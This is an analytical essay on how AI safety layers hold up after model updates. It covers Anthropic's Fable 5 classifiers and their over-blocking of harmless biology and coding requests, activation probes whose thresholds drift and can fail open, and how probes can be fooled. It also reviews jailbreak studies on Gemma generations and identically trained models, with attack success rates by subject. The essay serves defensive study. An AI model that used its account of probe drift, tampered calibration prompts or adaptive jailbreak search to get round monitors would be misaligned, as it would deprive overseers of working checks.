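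According to Anthropic, the researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved it.

The 99% figure also comes from Anthropic, and it covers one known technique. Sangfor's updates helped much less against later threats, so success against Amazon's technique is weak evidence about the next bypass. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging but gave no rate, so readers can't weigh the 99% against the increase in false positives.

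*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found coding tasks more restricted after the model came back. They also complained of blocked questions about basic biology, but the biology blocking dated from the launch, so it probably had little to do with the new cyber classifier.

Anthropic had two advantages over an army issuing a new canister. A company that runs its classifiers on its own servers can put a new one into every conversation at once, while the British needed weeks to get Hypo helmets to all their soldiers in France. Anthropic could also switch the model off while it worked on a fix, although the public lost access for 19 days. The 18 days of controls included negotiations and government testing, so training the classifier presumably took less time.

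### Harmless requests that the filters blocked

Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions. Outside testers found much higher rates, mainly because they chose different questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects results from three groups of testers. The exam questions in the table come from *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an unnamed author.

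| Tester | Material | Refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks from ten benchmarks | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| Unnamed tester | High-school biology exam | 15 of 15 |
| Unnamed tester | Virology exam | 11 of 15 |
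| Unnamed tester | Computer security exam | 0 of 15 |
| Unnamed tester | Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics exams | 0 of 45 |

Anthropic's 5% figure counts sessions, each of which may contain many requests, and includes any harmful requests that the classifiers flagged correctly. It is therefore not a false-positive rate, although a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief read it as one. It also averages over all users, so a security specialist could trigger the filter often even if most people never do. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8.

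The exam results suggest that the biology classifier reacted more to a question's subject than to its danger. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. With only 15 questions in each subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance, but the classifier blocked every high-school question, which fits Anthropic's statement that it launched the model with almost all biology blocked. The cyber classifier seems to have worked differently, since it did not block factual exam questions. Vals AI's security questions may have been more practical.

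*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that "What is protein?" triggered the fallback the day after launch but got a normal answer by the time the article came out. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between. If so, users and testers had no way of knowing which version they had used.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, TheZvi defends the broad filters by arguing that Anthropic was not going to offer the public an unfiltered model, so without the filters users would have gotten Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This answers most users' complaints well, because a biologist who fell back to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than before the launch.

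The swappable design is less helpful to people who need to know what Fable 5 can do. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to investigate attacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would have stored the test's secret questions.

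### The August biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses were exempt, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful research and dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm.

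Most everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork would now reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5. The company conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is probably the episode's best argument for replaceable layers. The company could start with a crude filter because it expected to replace it soon, without retraining the model. The British cotton pads of May 1915 were also a crude first response, but their fault was letting gas through rather than blocking too much.

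The body of the announcement doesn't say how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, and that number can't be worked out from the 85% cut in diverted requests. Suppose the launch classifier diverted 1,000 biology requests a day, of which 20 were dangerous. After an 85% cut, 150 requests would still be diverted, and those could include all 20 dangerous ones or none. Running the same dangerous requests through both classifiers would show how their detection rates differ, and Anthropic presumably did something similar when it checked the new version. Attackers would learn little if Anthropic published both rates.

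The new fallback model is a more capable Opus, so honest users lose less when the classifier flags their requests by mistake, but dangerous requests that the classifier catches also get better answers.

Some critics doubted that such broad restrictions were justified. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, Cremieux argues that the company made strong public claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of competence in biology. He fears that such claims could lead to harsh regulation and slow the discovery of treatments. Anthropic replies that its own assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help. It kept dual-use research blocked because of that finding, but most of the evidence for the finding again comes from the company itself.

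A classifier can intervene less often without becoming more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in the company's coding tool, partly because version 5.1 was allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to reduce interventions. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Users notice a false alarm at once and can switch to another provider, but a missed dangerous request may go unnoticed until it has harmed someone else.

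## Does a safety layer still work after the model under it is updated?

After an update, an activation probe usually still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, but it may flag far more or far fewer requests than before because the update shifts its scores and leaves its threshold unchanged. Resetting the threshold takes little effort, but someone first has to notice the problem. Guard models that read only the user's request avoid this problem, while those that read the updated model's answers are more likely to be affected.

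### Sixteen updates under a frozen probe

In the experiment from the first section, Shire and Kim trained their probes on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and read each model at the layer where the probe ranked prompts best. When an updated model replaced the old one, each probe kept its original threshold, which was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They define a probe as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and failing open if the rate falls to half or less.

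The first phase covered seven updates. Six turned a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one that follows instructions. The seventh replaced pretrained Llama 3 with pretrained Llama 3.1. The second phase covered nine updates, nearly all to models that already followed instructions. Shire and Kim also tested two of the first-phase updates on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 comparisons.

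| Phase | Comparisons | Failed closed | Failed open | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The largest rise in false positives, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing Mistral 7B with its instruction-following version. The probe's detection rate also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, so a developer who tested it only on harmful prompts would have thought the update had improved it. Detection rose in all ten comparisons that failed closed. False positives rose especially on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Shire and Kim also tried 250 safe prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. At one middle layer of the same Mistral model, the share that the probe flagged rose from 5.3% to 48.0%.

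Only the probe on Mistral 7B Instruct failed open, when version 0.2 replaced version 0.1. Its detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. This kind of failure is harder to notice in deployment, since users complain about refusals but rarely about answers they should not have received. It would also do more harm in a two-stage system like Anthropic's, because harmful exchanges the probe missed would never reach the larger classifier.

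The kind of update may not explain why the second phase's results look much better than the first's, because Shire and Kim also changed the input format. They fed the models plain text in the first phase and mostly used each model's own chat format in the second. Four of the second-phase updates were late training steps on models that already followed instructions. After these updates, the false-positive rate was between 0.78 and 1.06 times its earlier value. None of the models had more than about 9 billion weights, so large commercial models may behave differently.

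Shire and Kim also trained one Mistral model further on three public datasets, two for safety and one general. On a logarithmic scale, the safety datasets moved the probe's false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target as the general one did. One safety dataset contained some of the test prompts, but the other, which did not, gave nearly the same result. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. This is tentative because each dataset had only one training run. If it holds up, developers most need to recheck their probes after giving the base model more safety training.

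### How a shift in scores escapes AUROC

Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful requests follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 4. A threshold of 2.33 is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean and 1.67 below the harmful mean, so it flags 1% of harmless requests and about 95% of harmful ones.

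If an update raises every score by 1.3, the threshold is only 2.33 − 1.3 = 1.03 above the new harmless mean, and about 15% of harmless requests score above the threshold. If the update lowers every score by 1, the harmful mean drops to 3, only 0.67 above the threshold, and detection falls to about 75%.

| Change to every score | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
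| None | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |
| Raised by 1.3 | 15% | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Lowered by 1 | 0.04% | 75% | 0.998 |

As in the first section's example, AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores doesn't change. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The harmful score is therefore higher 99.8% of the time, which gives an AUROC of about 0.998.

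A change in spread can do similar damage. If the harmless scores keep their mean of 0 but their spread grows to 1.5, the threshold is only 2.33 ÷ 1.5 = 1.55 spreads above the mean, and it flags about 6% of harmless requests. AUROC falls only to 0.987. Shire and Kim found that real updates often change both the mean and the spread. Together, the two changes accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 second-phase comparisons at various layers, while the shift in the mean alone did so in 46.

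Stricter thresholds are more fragile because they are further out in the tail of the curve. The same rise of 1.3 would multiply false positives by about 7 at a 5% threshold, about 15 at 1%, and about 37 at 0.1%, the threshold Anthropic's researchers chose for several classifiers. Shire and Kim's results follow this pattern. Their worst update multiplied false positives by about 17 at the 1% threshold and about 5 at the 5% threshold, and the number of comparisons that failed in either direction was 11 at 1% and 6 at 5%.

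### Why the usual checks missed the failures

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, counted a previously good probe as stale if its AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 or fell below 0.70. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons, so none of the probes counted as stale under this rule, although 11 had failed. In a wider set of 156 comparisons at different layers of the first-phase models, the rule detected 1.9% of the damaged probes.

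Comparing the old and new models' internal states did not reliably reveal the damage either. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, a standard similarity measure stayed above 0.99 out of 1 at every layer, but the probe's false-positive rate roughly tripled.

This kind of update produces no error message, because the probe can still read the new internal states and return a score. A matching screw thread likewise guarantees only that a canister fits, but this matters less for gas masks because a canister works about equally well on any facepiece it fits. A probe on an updated model is more like the German and Japanese canisters that cyanogen chloride could get through in humid air. Those canisters looked the same and still screwed on, but they protected the wearer less because the air passing through them had changed.

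The equivalent of a soldier's tear-gas test is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and count how many the probe flags. In the 156 comparisons, this test caught 93.6% of the damaged probes and passed 88.6% of the undamaged ones. A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught slightly more, 96.6%, but passed only 54.3% of the undamaged probes, so a developer who relied on it would waste a lot of time on probes that still worked.

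### Simulated drift and real updates

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, March 2026) reported a much more severe failure. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. They then disturbed the embeddings slightly to imitate a model update. A disturbance of size 0.02 cut AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. With a slightly larger disturbance, the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes came with confidence above 0.8, so an operator who monitored only confidence would have had little warning.

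However, Sahoo and colleagues simulated this drift, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The disturbance may also have been larger than the turn of about 1 degree per embedding that they describe. Random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 numbers has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which would turn an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. Random noise also moves each text's embedding in a different direction, while a real update probably moves the embeddings of similar texts in similar ways.

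Real updates can rotate a model's internal states substantially without ruining a probe's ability to rank unsafe prompts above safe ones. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four pretrained models and used them unchanged on two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's answers. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A linear probe measures movement along only one direction, so changes at right angles to it don't affect the probe's score.

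This result is encouraging for reusing probes, and it doesn't contradict Shire and Kim, because Tsatsos judged the probes by AUROC and did not set their thresholds to a target rate. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were evidently detecting alarming language as well as harm.

Duan tested more kinds of update, using four types of probe on two fairly small models. In 2,520 comparisons, the result depended mostly on the kind of update. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with a small adapter did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantised model in 54%. Roughly one fine-tuned case in seven ended with an AUROC below 0.70.

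Across all the updates, the large drop was also more common in tests of probes for personal information (57%) than in tests of probes for harmful requests (36%). A probe could become less useful in practice even when its AUROC fell only modestly. For the harmful-request probes, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but the median fall in detection at a 1% false-positive rate was 10 percentage points.

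Shire and Kim saw much smaller drops in AUROC than Duan when they fine-tuned a model, and they could not explain the difference. Part of the difference may come from the choice of layer. Duan pooled six layers, good and bad, while Shire and Kim's main comparisons used only the best one. At other layers, Shire and Kim's first-phase probes lost up to 0.106 AUROC.

Duan recommends rechecking every probe after fine-tuning and spot-checking after quantisation. This is sensible if the recheck includes the false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

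### What each repair restores

Resetting the threshold is the easiest repair. The developer runs 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and sets the threshold near the tenth-highest score. In Shire and Kim's nine first-phase comparisons, this returned the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety, also resets a frozen probe's threshold using only harmless prompts.

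Resetting the threshold restores the old detection rate only if the harmful and harmless scores have moved together. In the example with normal curves, a new threshold of 3.63 would fully undo the rise of 1.3. Real updates can bring the two groups closer together. Before the worst Mistral update, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts. After the update it caught 79.1%, because it was flagging too many prompts, and after the reset it caught 35.1%.

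The stored prompts must resemble what the system's harmless users send. Developers should also protect them from tampering as carefully as they protect the probe itself, because altering a small share of them left the reset probe catching fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

Realignment keeps the probe and threshold unchanged and translates the new model's internal states into approximations of the old ones. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a mathematical map from the new states to the old. Duan found that 111 of 216 cases needed repair and that realignment fixed them all. A case counted as fixed if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

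Realigning the probe was less reliable at restoring the operating point. Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase comparisons with one kind of map, and in six of the nine with another. A developer who realigns a probe still has to measure its false-positive rate afterwards.

In 42 of Duan's cases, fitting a new probe to the updated model recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen probe had lost. This suggests that most of the information about harm survived the update but changed position. Retraining requires labelled examples of both harmful and harmless requests, and a new threshold for the new probe.

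An attempted repair can also make a probe worse. Probes usually rescale each number in the model's internal state by its average and spread in the training data, and one possible repair is to update those figures from live traffic. When Shire and Kim tried this with traffic that was 99% harmless, the false-positive rate was 5 to 24 times its target. Half of the training prompts had been harmful, so the old average lay between the harmful and harmless prompts. The update moved it in among the harmless ones, which pushed their scores up towards the threshold.

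Harmless prompts also can't show whether a probe still detects each type of harm. Shire and Kim altered some updates so that the probe would miss one category of harmful request. For one of the three categories tested, three of five altered models passed both the AUROC check and a check on the false-positive rate. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category caught all three. Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker tried to adapt to it, so it may work less well in practice. Even so, keeping a small secret set of harmful prompts takes little effort and helps protect a developer who can't fully trust a supplier's updates.

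Another option is to redesign the connection so that one probe fits many models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) ran several hundred reference texts through each model. They then represented each new input as a list of the angles between the model's internal state for that input and its state for each reference text. The list has the same length and order in every model, which makes it the closest thing probes have to a standard screw thread.

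These probes lost less performance than ordinary ones after updates. When they were moved to an entirely different model, they kept on average at least 85% of their AUROC above chance. Since chance is 0.5, a probe that scored 0.95 on its own model would on average score about 0.88 or better on another. Some transfers failed even though a new probe could still have detected the property. Bakker and Louizos measured detection at a false-positive rate of 10%, far higher than a deployed system could tolerate, so a developer would still have to set and test a strict threshold on each model.

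### Do guard models that read text hold up better?

A guard that reads only requests still works after the model under it is updated. The update does not change the words of a stored request, so the guard gives it the same score as before. But the guard may need replacing if the new model attracts different attacks.

Other changes to the system can also affect such a guard. Many AI systems look up documents and add them to the user's request before the model answers. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested five guards on harmful requests with and without passages from Wikipedia. The added passages were harmless, but they reversed the guards' verdicts on 10.9% of requests and 8.4% of answers. The researchers examined 150 of the reversed verdicts on answers and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. A developer who adds a search feature should therefore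 retest the guard even if the base model stays the same.

Guards that check answers depend more on the base model, because it writes those answers. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared guards on answers from ten models. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 60.0 on answers from Llama 2 and 91.2 on answers from Starling.

Some of that gap may come from F1 itself, which depends on how many of the answers are harmful. If half the answers are harmful, a guard that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 90. If only a tenth are harmful, the same guard has an F1 of 64. Llama 2 probably gave fewer harmful answers than most of the other models, and most of the guards had their lowest F1 on it. The ten models were also different products from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison shows that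 a guard's performance depends on which model wrote the answers, but not how much a typical update would change it.

A bigger change came with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports that guards trained on questions and answers struggle with this kind of text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that reasoning is often informal, unstructured and long. A guard can process it without any software changes, just as a probe can read an updated model's internal states, but the guard's training may not have prepared it for such text. None of these studies put a text guard and a probe through the same updates, so it is not yet known how much more durable answer guards are than probes.

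An answer guard can also seem to keep working after a model update because its verdicts depend little on the answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a test with 332 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, in which one answer turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The original guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest, a sign that its verdicts depended mainly on the prompt. Further training made it take the answers into account. A guard with the original fault would give steady results from one base model to the next but keep missing harm that appeared only in the answer.

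## Does updating a model change the threats it must be protected from?

An update can make a model vulnerable to different jailbreaks or increase the harm it can do when one succeeds. Either change can make a safety layer inadequate, even if the layer scores every stored test prompt as it did before. Newer models generally resist known attacks better than older ones, but their weaknesses differ from one version to the next. Anthropic concluded that its most capable model needed much broader protection in biology than earlier ones.

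### Four generations of Gemma

Google's Gemma models are openly available, so researchers can attack old and new versions under the same conditions. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) attacked four generations released between 2024 and 2026. A program disguised 400 harmful requests from HarmBench in many ways, sorted the attacks into 288 combinations of strategy, encoding and subject, and kept the best one for each combination. An attack succeeded if a second language model judged the answer harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran this search three times on each model, and each run had 200 rounds of 50 attempts.

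The table gives the average share of the kept attacks that succeeded. These rates measure how many kinds of attack a persistent search could make work, not how often an ordinary attempt would succeed. The last row gives the rate for the original, undisguised requests.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| All subjects | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
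| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Undisguised requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was easier to attack than the model it replaced, and Gemma 4 was the hardest of the four. The models' weak subjects changed even more than their overall vulnerability. If an operator had protected Gemma 2 with specialised classifiers for its two weakest subjects, cybercrime and copyright, both classifiers would work as before after an upgrade to Gemma 3, but neither would cover misinformation, where the attack success rate had risen from 17% to 80%. After a further upgrade to Gemma 4, the cybercrime classifier would have few successful attacks left to block.

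Mitra also replayed the attacks developed against each generation on the other three, and 1.4% to 7.9% of them drew harmful answers. Even the attacks developed against Gemma 3, the most vulnerable model, succeeded only 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. Attacks tailored to one generation therefore worked no better on another than undisguised requests did, although the comparison is rough because the two sets contain different mixes of subjects. A developer who tested a new model only with jailbreaks saved from the old one would probably see few of them succeed, but would learn little about how the model handles attacks tailored to it.

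The evidence that Gemma 3 was a step backwards is suggestive. Its lowest result in three runs, 32.9%, was higher than Gemma 2's highest, 30.6%. But two of the 20 ways to split six results into two groups of three separate the groups perfectly, so chance alone would produce a perfect separation 10% of the time. Three runs per model therefore could not have met the usual 5% standard. The undisguised requests add some support, since about 45 of 400 succeeded on Gemma 3, compared with about 21 on Gemma 2.

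The judge was a small model with 8 billion weights, and its labels are open to doubt. A larger model checked 46 answers that the judge had labeled harmful and gave 34 of them (74%) the same label. It confirmed 18 of 21 in cybercrime but only 6 of 9 in misinformation and 5 of 10 in copyright, so the rise in misinformation is less certain than the fall in cybercrime. Agreement beyond chance was weak, with a kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement, though kappa tends to be low when one judge gives nearly every answer the same label, as happened here.

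The measured transfer rate also depended heavily on the definition of success. The first version of the study, from June 2026, counted every answer that was not a refusal, and on that measure attacks transferred between generations much more often. For example, between 44% and 46% of the attacks from other generations got past Gemma 3's refusals. The November revision counted only harmful answers and found that most of the non-refusals were harmless.

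Mitra suspects that adding the ability to process images disrupted Gemma 3's safety training. Gemma 4 can also process images and did much better, so this ability isn't enough by itself to make a model vulnerable. A different mix of training data, a different method of safety training, or greater capability could also explain the result. The study covers only one model family, and its models also grew with each generation, so it can't separate these causes.

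### The same training, different weak points

Each Gemma generation had a new design and new training, so their different weak points are not very surprising. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found different weak points even in models with the same design, data and safety training.

For each of 25 collections of training data, the researchers took three models with 1 billion weights whose initial training differed only in its random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

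If the same prompts work best on two models, their results have a correlation close to 1. The figures below are averages, corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What differed between the two models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the order of the safety training | 0.984 |
| The initial training run, on the same data | 0.811 |
| The initial training run and the data | 0.779 |

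Repeating the initial training changed the weak points almost as much as repeating it on different data. Reusing the same random seed barely reduced the change. The team retrained one model twice from its original seed, and the weak points of the three versions had an average correlation of only 0.844, because small variations in how processors carry out calculations add up over a long training run.

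The differences matter most to someone deciding which attack to defend against first. Some of the prompts came from 91 attack templates, reusable pieces of text that an attacker can wrap around any request. The same template was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs that shared an initial training run, but in only 27% of pairs that did not. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new training run may need its own red-teaming, even if the developer has not changed the data.

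But old attacks could still work after a new run. The most effective 10% of prompts on one model succeeded only about 7% less often on a model from another run. This looks very different from the Gemma results, probably because Chang and colleagues counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success, as Mitra's first version did. Their prompts also came from public collections, whereas Mitra's search had adapted each attack to one model.

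These models were tiny by commercial standards, and the program that identified refusals missed many refusals, but human labels on four of the models showed the same pattern. If the pattern holds for larger models, a developer who only repeats the last stage of training can reuse most of the old red-teaming results. A real update usually changes the content of that stage as well as its order, so the correlation would probably be lower than 0.984.

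### New weaknesses in generated code

A model can also endanger its own user by writing insecure software. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) followed seven model families through three successive versions each. They gave 32 models 119 programming tasks and collected 100 programs per task from each model. They ran two tests on every program, one to check whether it worked and one to attack it. The instructions did not ask for secure code, as ordinary requests seldom do.

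In every family, the newest version wrote more programs that passed both tests than the first version did, but no family stopped writing programs that worked but were insecure. Among the newest flagship models, the share of such programs ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some updates brought back problems that an earlier version had almost eliminated. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely wrote code with integer overflows, which occur when a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of these errors among the newest models.

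Another weakness appeared because newer models used a more powerful technique. In one task, older models searched for a piece of text by comparing characters. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the search term as a regular expression, a small language for describing patterns. An attacker can write a pattern that takes so long to process that it ties up the computer.

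If a company scans AI-written code before using it, its scanner could therefore suit the old model's mistakes but not the new one's. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun their security checks after every change of model, and model makers to compare versions on each type of weakness, because a new version can be better on average but worse on some types.

### Known attacks work less well on newer models

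The overall trend is more encouraging. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful questions. They counted an attack as successful only if the model understood the original question and answered it completely. Their judge agreed with human labels on 95% of 330 difficult cases, so it was probably more reliable than Mitra's.

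The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single family. Huang and colleagues attribute this to better safety training. Developers may also have trained their newer models on these attacks, since all were public. If so, the trend is weaker evidence of how well newer models resist unpublished attacks.

Larger models were sometimes more vulnerable because they could follow complicated jailbreaks. Small models often failed to follow them and gave confused or irrelevant answers, while larger models gave the attacker more useful answers once their refusals failed. An update that makes a model more capable can therefore make it more vulnerable to attacks that its predecessor was too weak to follow.

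Recent Claude models show the same general improvement. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had complied with none of an outside partner's single harmful requests about cyberattacks, whether made plainly or with 30 public jailbreak techniques. This result covers the model and its classifiers together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the underlying model, Mythos 5, the best result so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection attacks, and Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on a benchmark of this kind.

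However, the system card reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded somewhat worse than earlier models in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely corrected this in its claude.ai app by changing the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before each conversation. A system prompt is one of the easiest safety layers to replace, so this was a quick way to cover a weakness the update had introduced. The change would not protect people who use the model through another company's app unless that company adds similar instructions.

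These results are compatible with the Gemma study. In Mitra's replays, old attacks mostly failed on newer models, and Gemma 4 resisted a new search for attacks better than any earlier generation. Updates probably reduce the number of attacks that work, but they also change which ones work, and a developer can't find the new ones by repeating old tests.

### When a more capable model needs broader protection

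If an updated model gives more useful answers, an attack that succeeds just as often as before becomes a greater threat. For example, Anthropic protected earlier models with classifiers that blocked a narrow selection of requests related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough, because models had become much better at real scientific work and well-funded groups might seek the model's help with very dangerous research.

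Anthropic distinguishes two levels of ability. A model at the lower level can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. A model at the higher level can replace the few world-class experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having reached the lower level. It judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the higher level, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

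Part of the evidence came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops. Anthropic paired each of six biologists, three of whom specialised in plant diseases, with an expert in using language models and asked the pairs to plan a defence against a hypothetical plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist produced better plans than all three pairs with one. The pairs had 16 hours, and the graders estimated that plans like these would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

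Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that reading, but six pairs is a very small sample. If all six had been equally able, non-specialist pairs would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Also, no pair worked without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate.

In another test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. However, testers found it weak at producing original ideas and recovering from serious mistakes, which is the main reason Anthropic placed it below the higher level.

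A narrow filter is more useful against beginners than against experts, because a beginner is likely to ask recognisably about weapons, while an expert team can ask for help with individual steps that look like normal research. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from a component of snake venom. Once a model can speed up expert research, some requests that used to be safe to answer become dangerous, even though their wording is the same.

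Anthropic therefore kept the older classifiers and added new ones that covered almost all of biology. Even after the August revision, the protection was much broader than the original weapons filter.

The fallback shows how much the threat depends on the model. If a researcher asks Fable 5 about virology, the system sends the question to Opus 5, which may well answer it. Anthropic considers this acceptable because Opus 5 is less capable in biology. The question is therefore treated as a threat only on Fable 5, unless it also triggers the older filter.

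More dangerous answers can also justify a stricter threshold. In the previous section's example with normal curves, a threshold of 2.33 flagged 1% of harmless requests and missed about 5% of harmful ones. If an update left the classifier's scores unchanged but made each missed request ten times as damaging, the operator would have to cut the misses to about 0.5% to keep the expected damage the same. Lowering the threshold to about 1.4 would do this, but the classifier would then flag about 8% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

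Not every update requires broader protection. Mythos 5.1 was more capable in biology than Mythos 5, but Anthropic judged that it also fell below the higher level and kept the same restrictions on research biology. Setting protection by level is practical, but a model can become much more capable within a level before its safeguards change.

Classifiers also don't prevent theft. The system card warns that a determined and well-funded state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing its weights. The thief could then run the base model without any of the layers around it. Each gain in ability makes the weights more valuable to steal, and protecting them requires better computer security.

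### A new gas, a new wearer or neither?

Gas masks also had to protect against new threats, but the wearers' lungs stayed the same, and issuing a better mask did not introduce a new gas. By contrast, an AI developer who replaces the base model can change both how easily attacks succeed and how much damage they do.

A change of gas is a good parallel for what attackers do. Armies looked for gases that enemy masks would not stop, as the Americans did with cyanogen chloride, and people who write jailbreaks also keep trying until something gets through. The parallel doesn't explain why the weak points moved between Gemma generations, since Google had changed the model and Mitra used the same search on all four.

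Updating a model is more like changing the mask's wearer. Two soldiers with the same size of mask could have leaks in different places because their faces differed, so armies tested the fit on each man. Chang and colleagues' models had the same training but different weak points, so each would also need its own test. However, a new wearer is about as easily poisoned as the last one and adds no gas to the air, whereas replacing an older Claude model with Mythos 5 increased the harm that a successful attack could do.

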